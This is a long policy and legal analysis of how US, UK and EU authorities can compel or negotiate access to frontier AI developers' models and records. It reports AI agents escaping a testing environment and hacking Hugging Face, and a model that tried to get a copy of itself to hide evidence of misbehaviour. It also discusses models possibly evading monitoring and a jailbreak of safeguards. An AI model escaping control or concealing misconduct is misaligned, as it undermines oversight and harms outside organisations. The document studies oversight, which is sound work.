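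The Hugging Face breach then led several states to look into safety testing. On 4 August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they demanded all materials on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, the unreleased model involved and the company's internal review. That month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to produce documents in an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law (*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026).

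California went furthest. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, four months after the breach became public, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53.

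Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the court has not yet tested any of the allegations. If the numbers are right, state lawyers learned of some 50 incidents that the public had not heard about, without testing any models.

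They seem to have learned little else from the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) repeats the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

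The state could have first asked a court to enforce the subpoena. Suing put it in a stronger position, with the right to demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, but the process may take years.

Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the conduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The penalty matters only if the state can prove a great many violations. The order to change practices could matter much more, but the judge would have to decide what a safe testing environment looks like, with no technical help except from the experts each side hires.

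The objection that prosecutors act too late has some force here. California sued after the agents had broken into another company, and the complaint describes a further escape in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached only five customer datasets, but a state that sued after an AI-assisted biological attack would punish the company without protecting anyone from that attack. The best reply is that companies take more care when they expect to be sued. This is plausible, but one unfinished case cannot show how much more care they take.

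### The Federal Trade Commission's two tools

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and shares responsibility for competition law. It has two main ways to make an AI company answer questions.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing. The FTC does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law, which makes section 6(b) useful for studying an industry. Orders to ten or more companies generally need clearance from the White House budget office, so the FTC tends to stop at nine. Nine orders would still reach nearly every American developer of the most capable AI models.

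In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about cloud companies' large investments in AI developers. A year later its staff published a report warning that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, give the investors sensitive information about their partners and affect rivals' access to computing power and engineers. The study ended with the report rather than a lawsuit, which is usual for 6(b) studies.

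The FTC could ask the question that California put to OpenAI without a new law. It could order every large developer to list each time it lost control of an agent, and then publish the totals. Such an order would best fit the commission's remit if it concerned what companies had told customers about safety. The companies would still be reporting on themselves.

The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate possible violations. A demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The recipient can ask the commission to narrow or cancel it, and if the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC must go to court. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* also gives the commission an older subpoena power, but in consumer-protection investigations it has to use civil investigative demands.

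In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for detailed accounts of how the company trained its models, assessed their risks and handled complaints. The commission wanted to know whether OpenAI had harmed people through poor data security or false statements that ChatGPT made about them. Two years later the FTC had announced neither a complaint nor a settlement.

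The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its year-old settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The FTC has had the power to question AI companies under both administrations, so how much it learns about them depends largely on who runs it.

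### Congressional committees

A congressional committee can investigate a company to inform legislation without alleging a crime. Committees often begin by requesting documents in a letter, and the company can refuse. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records about the breach "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

The next step is a subpoena, which many House committee chairs can issue without a vote, often after notifying or consulting the senior member of the other party, according to Baker Botts' *New Majority, New Scrutiny* (2026). Staff may interview current and former employees in private, and the committee may call executives to a public hearing. Companies have less protection than in court because Congress has long held that it need not respect attorney-client privilege. A company could contest this, since the Supreme Court observed in 2020 that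 people who receive congressional subpoenas keep that privilege.

If a company defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies. Sharma's *Companies that courted Donald Trump brace for congressional investigations* reports that lawyers and congressional staff expect Trump's Justice Department to ignore referrals from Democrats, but still expect most companies to cooperate, partly out of fear of the next administration. That fear is reasonable, since prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges.

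Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. They have promised many subpoenas but given few details about AI. Robert Garcia, the expected chair of the House Oversight Committee, responded to the results with "Lawyer up." He then named the Trump family, immigration enforcement, corporate corruption and the financier Jeffrey Epstein as his four priorities. Replying to a suggestion of televised trials for technology executives, Senator Ed Markey wrote that Democrats would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

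Barrientos's *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the House science committee, has said she will focus on "responsible regulations for AI". Maggie Hassan, the expected chair of the Senate homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety and for several investigators. National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* treats such hiring as a better guide to a committee's plans than its members' speeches, and predicts document requests and testimony on AI safety incidents and model testing.

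Competition for attention may slow this down. In late November, most of the statements collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) were about Nvidia, whose chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent had become a scandal. It is also unclear which committee would lead on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel, but that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' territory. Without a lead committee, a company such as OpenAI could receive overlapping demands from several chairs, each with a few staff who understand the answers.

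## Whether access by agreement is enough

An agreement places little burden on a company while the tests go well. The case for legal powers depends on what companies do when a test could delay a launch or embarrass them. In early 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were already pressing the new British institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. At the time, no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

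### Faults fixed and tests refused

The best-documented case of a test finding a serious problem before release is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in April 2026. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. OpenAI worked on the fault after hearing about it, as supporters of agreements predict, but AISI was unable to verify the final version before the model went on sale.

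There is other evidence of cooperation. *AI Security Institute*, an encyclopedia article, credits AISI with finding several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and says they were gone by the time the model launched. AISI also helped attack the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, alongside the US government and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours on this. On 8 July the AI minister told Parliament that AISI already had early access to recent core models from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

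Cooperation got harder later that summer. In late July AISI discovered that agents had taken unintended actions in its own tests, which it had been running with some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were involved, so the published findings embarrassed both companies. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. By 25 September Anthropic had declined a second time, ITPro reported.

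No reporting connects the refusals to the incident, and OpenAI, which had much the same reason to be annoyed, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra that month. British officials suspected American protectionism, which fits the White House's reported request that both companies withhold new models from Britain. If they are right, the British arrangement failed because of pressure from the White House, and a British law would have to deal with the White House too. The EU's access was no better. Its cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 only in September and did not have Mythos 5.1.

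Critics still object to the reliance on voluntary access. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on it "has no teeth". MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

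### What testers get when companies agree

The fullest public description of access under an agreement comes from METR (2026), a private evaluator that tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's willingness to volunteer this suggests that it cared about more than appearances.

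In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says that it changed no conclusions at their request. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR was testing Sol's abilities and could not establish whether future models might simply be getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It wrote that answering this question requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in an ordinary test before release.

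Sol was also one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's testing environment. Evaluators do not normally inspect such environments when they test a model before release.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025 routinely let outsiders observe only a model's behaviour. A model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as one with no such objective. They do not blame this on the agreements being voluntary, since the laws they examined mostly call for the same kind of evidence. They propose adding analysis of the model's internal signals to the existing voluntary arrangements. Making access compulsory would not help much if the law required only the kind of access companies already give.

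### The June 2026 export controls

The American government can restrain an AI company using powers that no testing agreement mentions. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model with exceptional hacking ability. Fable was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to approved partners working on cyber-defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

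Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not specify its security concern. The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards by prompting it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that recalling models for such faults would stop every developer from releasing anything. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

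*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could bypass the guardrails and misuse the models. That fear deserves some weight, because only Fable's safeguards kept the general public from using Mythos's abilities, and on the first day nobody could be sure how far a hole in them went. Anthropic had also argued that an earlier Mythos was too dangerous for broad release. But if the company's tests are right, the specific evidence was thin, and pulling a product used by hundreds of millions of people was a drastic response to it.

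On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model.

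Anthropic also promised designated officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to support the testing. The government may therefore have got more access through 18 days of export controls than through the earlier agreement. Anthropic had learned that helping officials test a model before launch did not protect it from an order three days after launch.

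### OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the administration asked it to limit the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) explains that the company had expected a staggered launch, but not that the government would approve each customer and hold the number to around 20. The limited preview began on 26 June. CAISI kept testing the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model reached the public on 9 July.

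Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part, and that reviewers flagged concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The reviewers' concerns included abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity.

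This looks like the best American evidence that access by agreement can work. Officials examined an unreleased model, OpenAI changed it, and the launch was delayed. But OpenAI agreed to this two weeks after the government had forced its closest rival's best models offline, so it is impossible to tell how much of its cooperation came from goodwill.

OpenAI did object to the arrangement. In a staff memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman called it "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal says that OpenAI, like Anthropic, considered the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

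### A licensing system without a licensing law

Under an ordinary licensing law, a company applies for permission, officials judge the application against published criteria, and a company they turn down can appeal. Critics say that in June 2026 American developers needed permission but had no published criteria and no way to appeal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria, officials could favour one company over another, and the other company would have no obvious way to prove it.

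The White House rejects the description. When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest with the companies. This matches the June executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing, but it does not account for the export controls, which rested on other powers.

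The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that those controls are now an implicit threat to every developer, which makes the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can decide in secret who gets a model and when. It gives the example of an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they cannot read the framework.

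Critics often propose giving the government more formal power. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, disagrees and has blamed the push for government approval of models for slowing America down.

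### Whether a company can say no

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the export controls arrived in June. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers therefore read the June order as further punishment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

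OpenAI was on better terms with the White House but faced restrictions two weeks after Anthropic did, which suggests that the security worries were real. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had refused to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If Anthropic refused before it received the order, the government may have treated the two companies differently mainly because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic didn't.

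No statute penalises a company for declining a test, and Meta had no agreement with CAISI in May 2026, apparently without suffering for it. Refusal looks riskier for the leading developers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and investors would worry about a company whose main product the government could switch off. Quartz reports that OpenAI was in talks about the government taking a stake in it while officials were reviewing its model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the American scheme, and that doubt seems fair.

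Cooperation in the United States is therefore poor evidence that agreements work without the threat of retaliation. Britain is a better test because AISI has no comparable means of retaliation. AISI received several important models before release but lost access to Mythos 5.1.

### The September 2026 accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September relies on the companies' own controls, checked by internal teams, outside auditors and board committees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the controls should cover training as well as deployment, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. On paper, the accord therefore covers internal work that pre-release tests miss.

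The accord provides for no penalties. It also sets no standards for the auditors to apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and said he would soon name someone to oversee it, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They add that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers, or had promised to.

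Nearly six weeks later, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The same report notes that companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them. The closest thing to monitoring so far is the 3 December meeting with officials. None of the deadlines the companies accepted there has passed, so there is no evidence of compliance to examine yet.

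### A public log of access

Records that governments already hold could settle much of this dispute. In January 2026 the UK government was asked in Parliament whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rost points out that no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access, and the British public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper.

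A useful log would have an entry for every major release, including models that no official tested. It would give the date of the request, the version and kind of access the testers wanted, what they received and for how many days, and any reason for a refusal. It would also record whether the testers found a serious fault, whether the launch date changed, and whether they could test the fix. Governments could publish each entry some time after the model's release, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. That would deal with most objections about security and commercial secrecy.

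The entries to read first would be those where a test went badly. If companies usually delayed the launch, allowed a second test and handed over their next model as readily as before, the case for compulsory access would be much weaker. If access shrank after bad results, relying on agreements would be hard to defend. The American entries would need to be split at 12 June 2026, because cooperation before the export controls is better evidence of goodwill than cooperation after them.

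A log of requests would still leave out any model the government did not know to ask for. For the government to learn of such models, companies would have to declare the powerful models they use only internally. At present, an evaluator working by agreement has to take their word for which models exist.

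## How far the law lets an agency compel a firm

If a government does not trust a company's account of which models exist or how they behaved in tests, it can pass a law that compels the company to answer. Courts decide how much such a law may compel. American judges have argued over the limits since the 1890s, mostly in cases about railways, tobacco, newspapers and salt. In the early cases they protected companies from several broad demands. Since the 1940s they have let agencies demand nearly any business record relevant to a lawful inquiry.

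The companies' objections rest mainly on two amendments to the US Constitution. The Fourth forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Fifth protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case and requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

### Railway books

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) through the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. *The Original FTC* (Nachmany, 2025) traces the law to complaints that railways favoured some customers and charged more per mile for short journeys than for long ones. Under section 12, the commission could inquire into how a railway ran its business and demand the information it needed for its duties. It could also summon witnesses from anywhere in the country and order them to bring books, contracts and other papers. It could not punish anyone who refused, but in *ICC v. Brimson* (1894)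 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that federal courts could enforce its subpoenas.

A subpoena is of limited use if the company's books don't contain the answer. Some railways would not say which permanent improvements they had entered as running costs, so the Interstate Commerce Commission could not work out what a railway cost to run or whether its rates were fair. In 1906, at the commission's request, Congress let it prescribe the form of every account and barred railways from keeping any others. Its examiners could see the accounts at any time, and a railway that refused owed $500 a day. Anyone who falsified an entry faced up to three years in prison, and an examiner who leaked what he had seen faced up to two.

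An AI evaluator would probably gain more from the power to prescribe what a firm records than from a subpoena. Developers decide for themselves what to log during a test, and an agency that could prescribe the log would know what to ask for afterwards. In *ICC v. Goodrich Transit* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Interstate Commerce Commission's bookkeeping rules, which shipping companies had complained were different from the methods they already used.

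The commission had less success when it questioned people. In November 1906 it opened an inquiry into railway mergers without having received a complaint, partly to advise Congress on new laws. It questioned Edward Harriman, president of the Union Pacific, which had been buying shares in other railways. The commission asked whether he and two associates had bought Illinois Central shares for much less than $175 each, intending to sell them to his own company. He refused to answer.

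In *Harriman v. ICC* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Harriman against the Interstate Commerce Commission. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the commission could compel testimony only about matters that might have been the subject of a complaint, meaning a specific breach of the law, and not simply to advise Congress. Holmes was interpreting the statute and left open whether Congress could grant a wider power, though he plainly disliked the idea. Justice William Day dissented. He thought Congress had wanted the commission to gather information for future laws, and he noted that witnesses had testified in earlier inquiries of this kind without objecting.

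Congress amended the law in 1910 to let the commission investigate any question arising under it. Davis (1947), in *The Administrative Power of Investigation*, adds that by 1917 the court was allowing the commission to investigate railways' political spending.

Examiners using the 1906 power asked the Louisville & Nashville Railroad for its correspondence, and the railway refused. In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the railway, because the statute covered "accounts, records, and memoranda" and did not mention correspondence. The court was also troubled that the demand included advice from the railway's lawyers. Congress later added correspondence to the list.

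The commission lost both cases because of the wording of its statute, which Congress could amend. An AI law that let an agency see "test records" would invite the same dispute over whether the term covers staff messages.

### From fishing expeditions to official curiosity

Two years before *Harriman*, the Supreme Court dealt with a demand that was too broad on any wording. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, was investigating the tobacco trade for antitrust offences. It summoned Hale, the secretary and treasurer of a supplier called MacAndrews & Forbes, and told him to bring every agreement and all correspondence between the company and six other firms since it was founded, and every letter it had received from 13 more.

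In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a corporation cannot withhold papers on the ground that they would incriminate it. The court reasoned that the state creates corporations and grants them privileges, so it may check how they use those privileges. But the court also held that the Fourth Amendment protects corporations from unreasonable demands, and it found the prosecutors' demand for one company's papers "far too sweeping". Handing over so many papers would have made it hard for the company to carry on business, and the prosecutors had not shown that they needed them. Hale still lost, because he had refused to answer any questions or produce any documents.

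In the 1920s the FTC claimed an unlimited right to look through company papers for possible unfair practices. It demanded all the letters and telegrams that the American Tobacco Company had exchanged with its wholesale customers during 1921, and even more from a rival, P. Lorillard. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924) Holmes, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, held that the statute gave access only to documentary evidence, not to all documents. The FTC had to give some reason to think that the papers contained evidence. Holmes would not believe that Congress had authorised "fishing expeditions into private papers" unless it said so in the clearest terms.

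As late as 1936, in *Jones v. SEC*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared an investigation without specified grounds to a search warrant without stated facts. Davis thinks this attitude had died out by 1940. He mainly credits Congress, which kept giving new agencies wide powers of inquiry while the courts tried to limit them. The public had also grown used to regulation, and regulators could not do their jobs without facts.

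The change is clear in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946). A Labor Department official had subpoenaed records from newspaper publishers to find out whether the minimum-wage law covered them and, if so, whether they were breaking it. The publishers objected that the official had brought no charge and was only looking for grounds for one. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that description but enforced the subpoenas. It reasoned that there had been a search only in a figurative sense, because nobody had entered the publishers' offices or seized anything, and the publishers had been able to object before a judge. The official therefore did not need the probable cause that police need for a warrant. The court also worried that most investigations could never start if companies could insist on proof before opening their records.

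The U.S. Supreme Court went a little further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). A court decree had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. Four years after the producers reported that they were complying, the FTC, with no evidence of a violation, told them to report again in detail, including all their prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Two companies refused. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. He wrote that even "official curiosity" would be enough to justify the FTC's demand.

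Courts still apply Jackson's test. The agency must have legal authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A company that finds a demand excessive should first ask the agency to narrow it. If that fails, it needs evidence of the burden to convince a court.

Agencies can pass this test easily, which made some judges uneasy. Davis notes that Jackson himself had worried in 1947 that the courts were drifting towards enforcing subpoenas automatically. Most of companies' remaining protection comes from the first condition, because an agency has only the powers that a legislature gave it. The FTC can question AI developers using the power it used against the salt companies. CAISI has no statute giving it such a power, so it cannot compel companies to provide information, even when its requests are reasonable.

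### Entering the building

The rules are stricter when officials want to enter a firm's premises. A federal statute once allowed workplace-safety inspectors to enter businesses without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held that such an inspection violated the Fourth Amendment. Inspectors can still get a warrant fairly easily, because they need to show less than police looking for evidence of a crime (Landynski 1986, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc*). It can be enough that the company is due for inspection under a neutral plan.

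The U.S. Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where inspectors may need no warrant. In 45 years it had recognised four, which the digital-rights group EFF lists as selling alcohol, selling guns, mining, and running a car junkyard. Even in these industries, the law must limit the inspectors. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the court allowed mine inspections without a warrant partly because they were so regular and predictable that the statute was an adequate substitute for a warrant.

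Los Angeles tried to bring hotels within the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance let the police demand to see a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required for most government inspection*, Little reads the decision as narrowing the exception.

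Congress could try to add frontier AI to the four industries. The court contrasted hotels with industries that pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and supporters of inspection would say that a model able to help with a biological weapon qualifies. But the court also gave weight to detailed rules written for the particular industry, and the United States has few of those for frontier AI. For now, an American agency that wanted to inspect an AI laboratory unannounced should expect to need a warrant.

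### Trade secrets and forced statements

A company that cannot block a demand for information may still argue that the government must pay for disclosing it. Pesticide makers must file safety data with the Environmental Protection Agency to register their products, and a federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property and that disclosing it can therefore be a taking that requires compensation.

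Monsanto could seek payment for trade secrets it filed from 1972 to 1978, because the statute then guaranteed their confidentiality. It had no such claim for data it filed after 1978, because it chose to file when the statute already set out how the agency would use and disclose the data.

A legislature can avoid most legal claims from AI developers by stating the disclosure rules before it collects anything, but notice is not always enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand for the state, which could then publish them. The companies had fair warning, but the court thought the state was asking them to give up valuable secrets merely to go on selling a lawful product.

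An agency is in a much stronger legal position if it keeps a company's trade secrets confidential. Even Holmes, in *American Tobacco*, counted their possible exposure among the lesser objections. The harder questions are about what the agency may do with the material later, including whether it may use it as evidence against the company.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also limits forced statements. It gives little protection to a company that has to hand over existing documents, and the newspapers in *Oklahoma Press* lost their First Amendment argument because the wage law treated them like any other business. A law that makes a company write something new is more open to challenge. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments have been able to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts review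 laws that demand an opinion much more strictly.

In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California applied that stricter review to two state laws. One made social-media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The other made online services assess the harm they might do to children and give the assessment to the state on request. The court found that both probably violated the First Amendment.

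The children's case is the more worrying of the two for supporters of SB 53, because SB 53 also makes companies write about risk. A developer could argue that its estimate of a remote catastrophe is an opinion, not a fact. California could answer that the children's law pushed companies to judge which lawful content was harmful, whereas SB 53 covers deaths, cyberattacks and the company's own precautions. California's argument seems stronger.

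Elon Musk's company xAI sued over another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their models on. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown anything distinctive about its own. Because the ruling concerns a fairly general summary, it offers little guidance on a law requiring the publication of, for example, full test results.

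### A demand for logs, messages and weights

Suppose Congress lets an agency investigate whether AI developers' safety claims are true and gives it the power to subpoena documents. A developer has said it tested a new model in a sealed environment and its safeguards held, but the model turns out to have escaped during a test. The agency demands the logs of every test in the eight weeks before release, staff messages about those tests, and a copy of the model's weights.

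The agency could easily compel the company to hand over the logs, because it has authority to check the claim, the demand covers one model and a fixed period, and the logs are directly relevant. If the company objected that the logs were enormous, under *Morton Salt* it would have to offer evidence of the cost and ask for a narrower demand first. It would have a stronger objection if the logs contained working attacks on other people's software. Even then, a judge would be more likely to impose conditions on how the agency stores the logs than to let the company withhold them.

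Staff messages are the best evidence of what people at the company knew, so relevance is no obstacle either. But a demand for every message since the company was founded would be too broad, as the subpoena in *Hale* was. The agency would do better to name the employees who ran or approved the tests, give dates, and list the subjects it cares about. It would have to leave out legal advice. The word "documents" should cover messages, though an agency with a narrower statute might be refused them, as the ICC was in 1915.

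A demand for a model's weights is the hardest to defend, although it is about as definite as a demand can be. The company would first dispute the agency's authority, because weights are stored as a file, like a document, but are also the product itself. In *Morton Salt*, one company warned that a power to demand reports would let the FTC make car manufacturers file cars, and Justice Jackson replied that the power stopped well short of that. An agency that can only demand reports would probably fail to get the weights. An agency whose statute covers "tangible things", as the FTC's does for civil investigative demands, would have a better chance.

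The relevance of the weights is also a problem. The agency wants to know whether the test environment was sealed and what the company knew, and the weights record neither. They would be relevant to whether the safeguards work, because an evaluator could run the model and try to break the safeguards, but the evaluator could do that on the company's own servers.

The burden is also unusual. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but a thief who got it from the agency would have the company's most valuable asset, and nobody could get it back. Under *Oklahoma Press*, a demand must be adequate "but not excessive", and a full copy looks excessive if the agency could answer its question through supervised access.

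A subpoena for documents does not clearly let an agency make a company host government testers on its machines. If officials went to the company's offices to run the tests, a judge might treat the visit as an inspection and require a warrant. Testing on the company's machines may therefore need a clearer statute than taking the weights would, even though it is less intrusive. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would settle the question of authority by requiring developers to hand over weights, among other things, on request, but courts would still consider whether a particular request was reasonable.

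### Limits in European law

The European Commission doesn't need a judge's approval to fine a company that refuses a request, so the limits on its powers matter mostly when a company challenges it in the EU's courts. One limit is proportionality, which requires an authority to choose the least burdensome measure that would achieve its purpose and to keep the burden proportionate to the aim.

EU competition cases suggest how strict the courts may be about the Commission's requests for information under the AI Act, since its powers in the two areas are similar. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled detailed requests to cement makers because the Commission, more than two years into its investigation, had still explained its suspicions too vaguely. An American agency would not have had that problem, since it can demand information without suspecting a breach. The courts may be less strict about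 the AI Act, which does not require the Commission to suspect a breach either.

European companies are also better protected than American corporations, which have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989) the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents even if they prove an infringement, but need not give answers that admit one.

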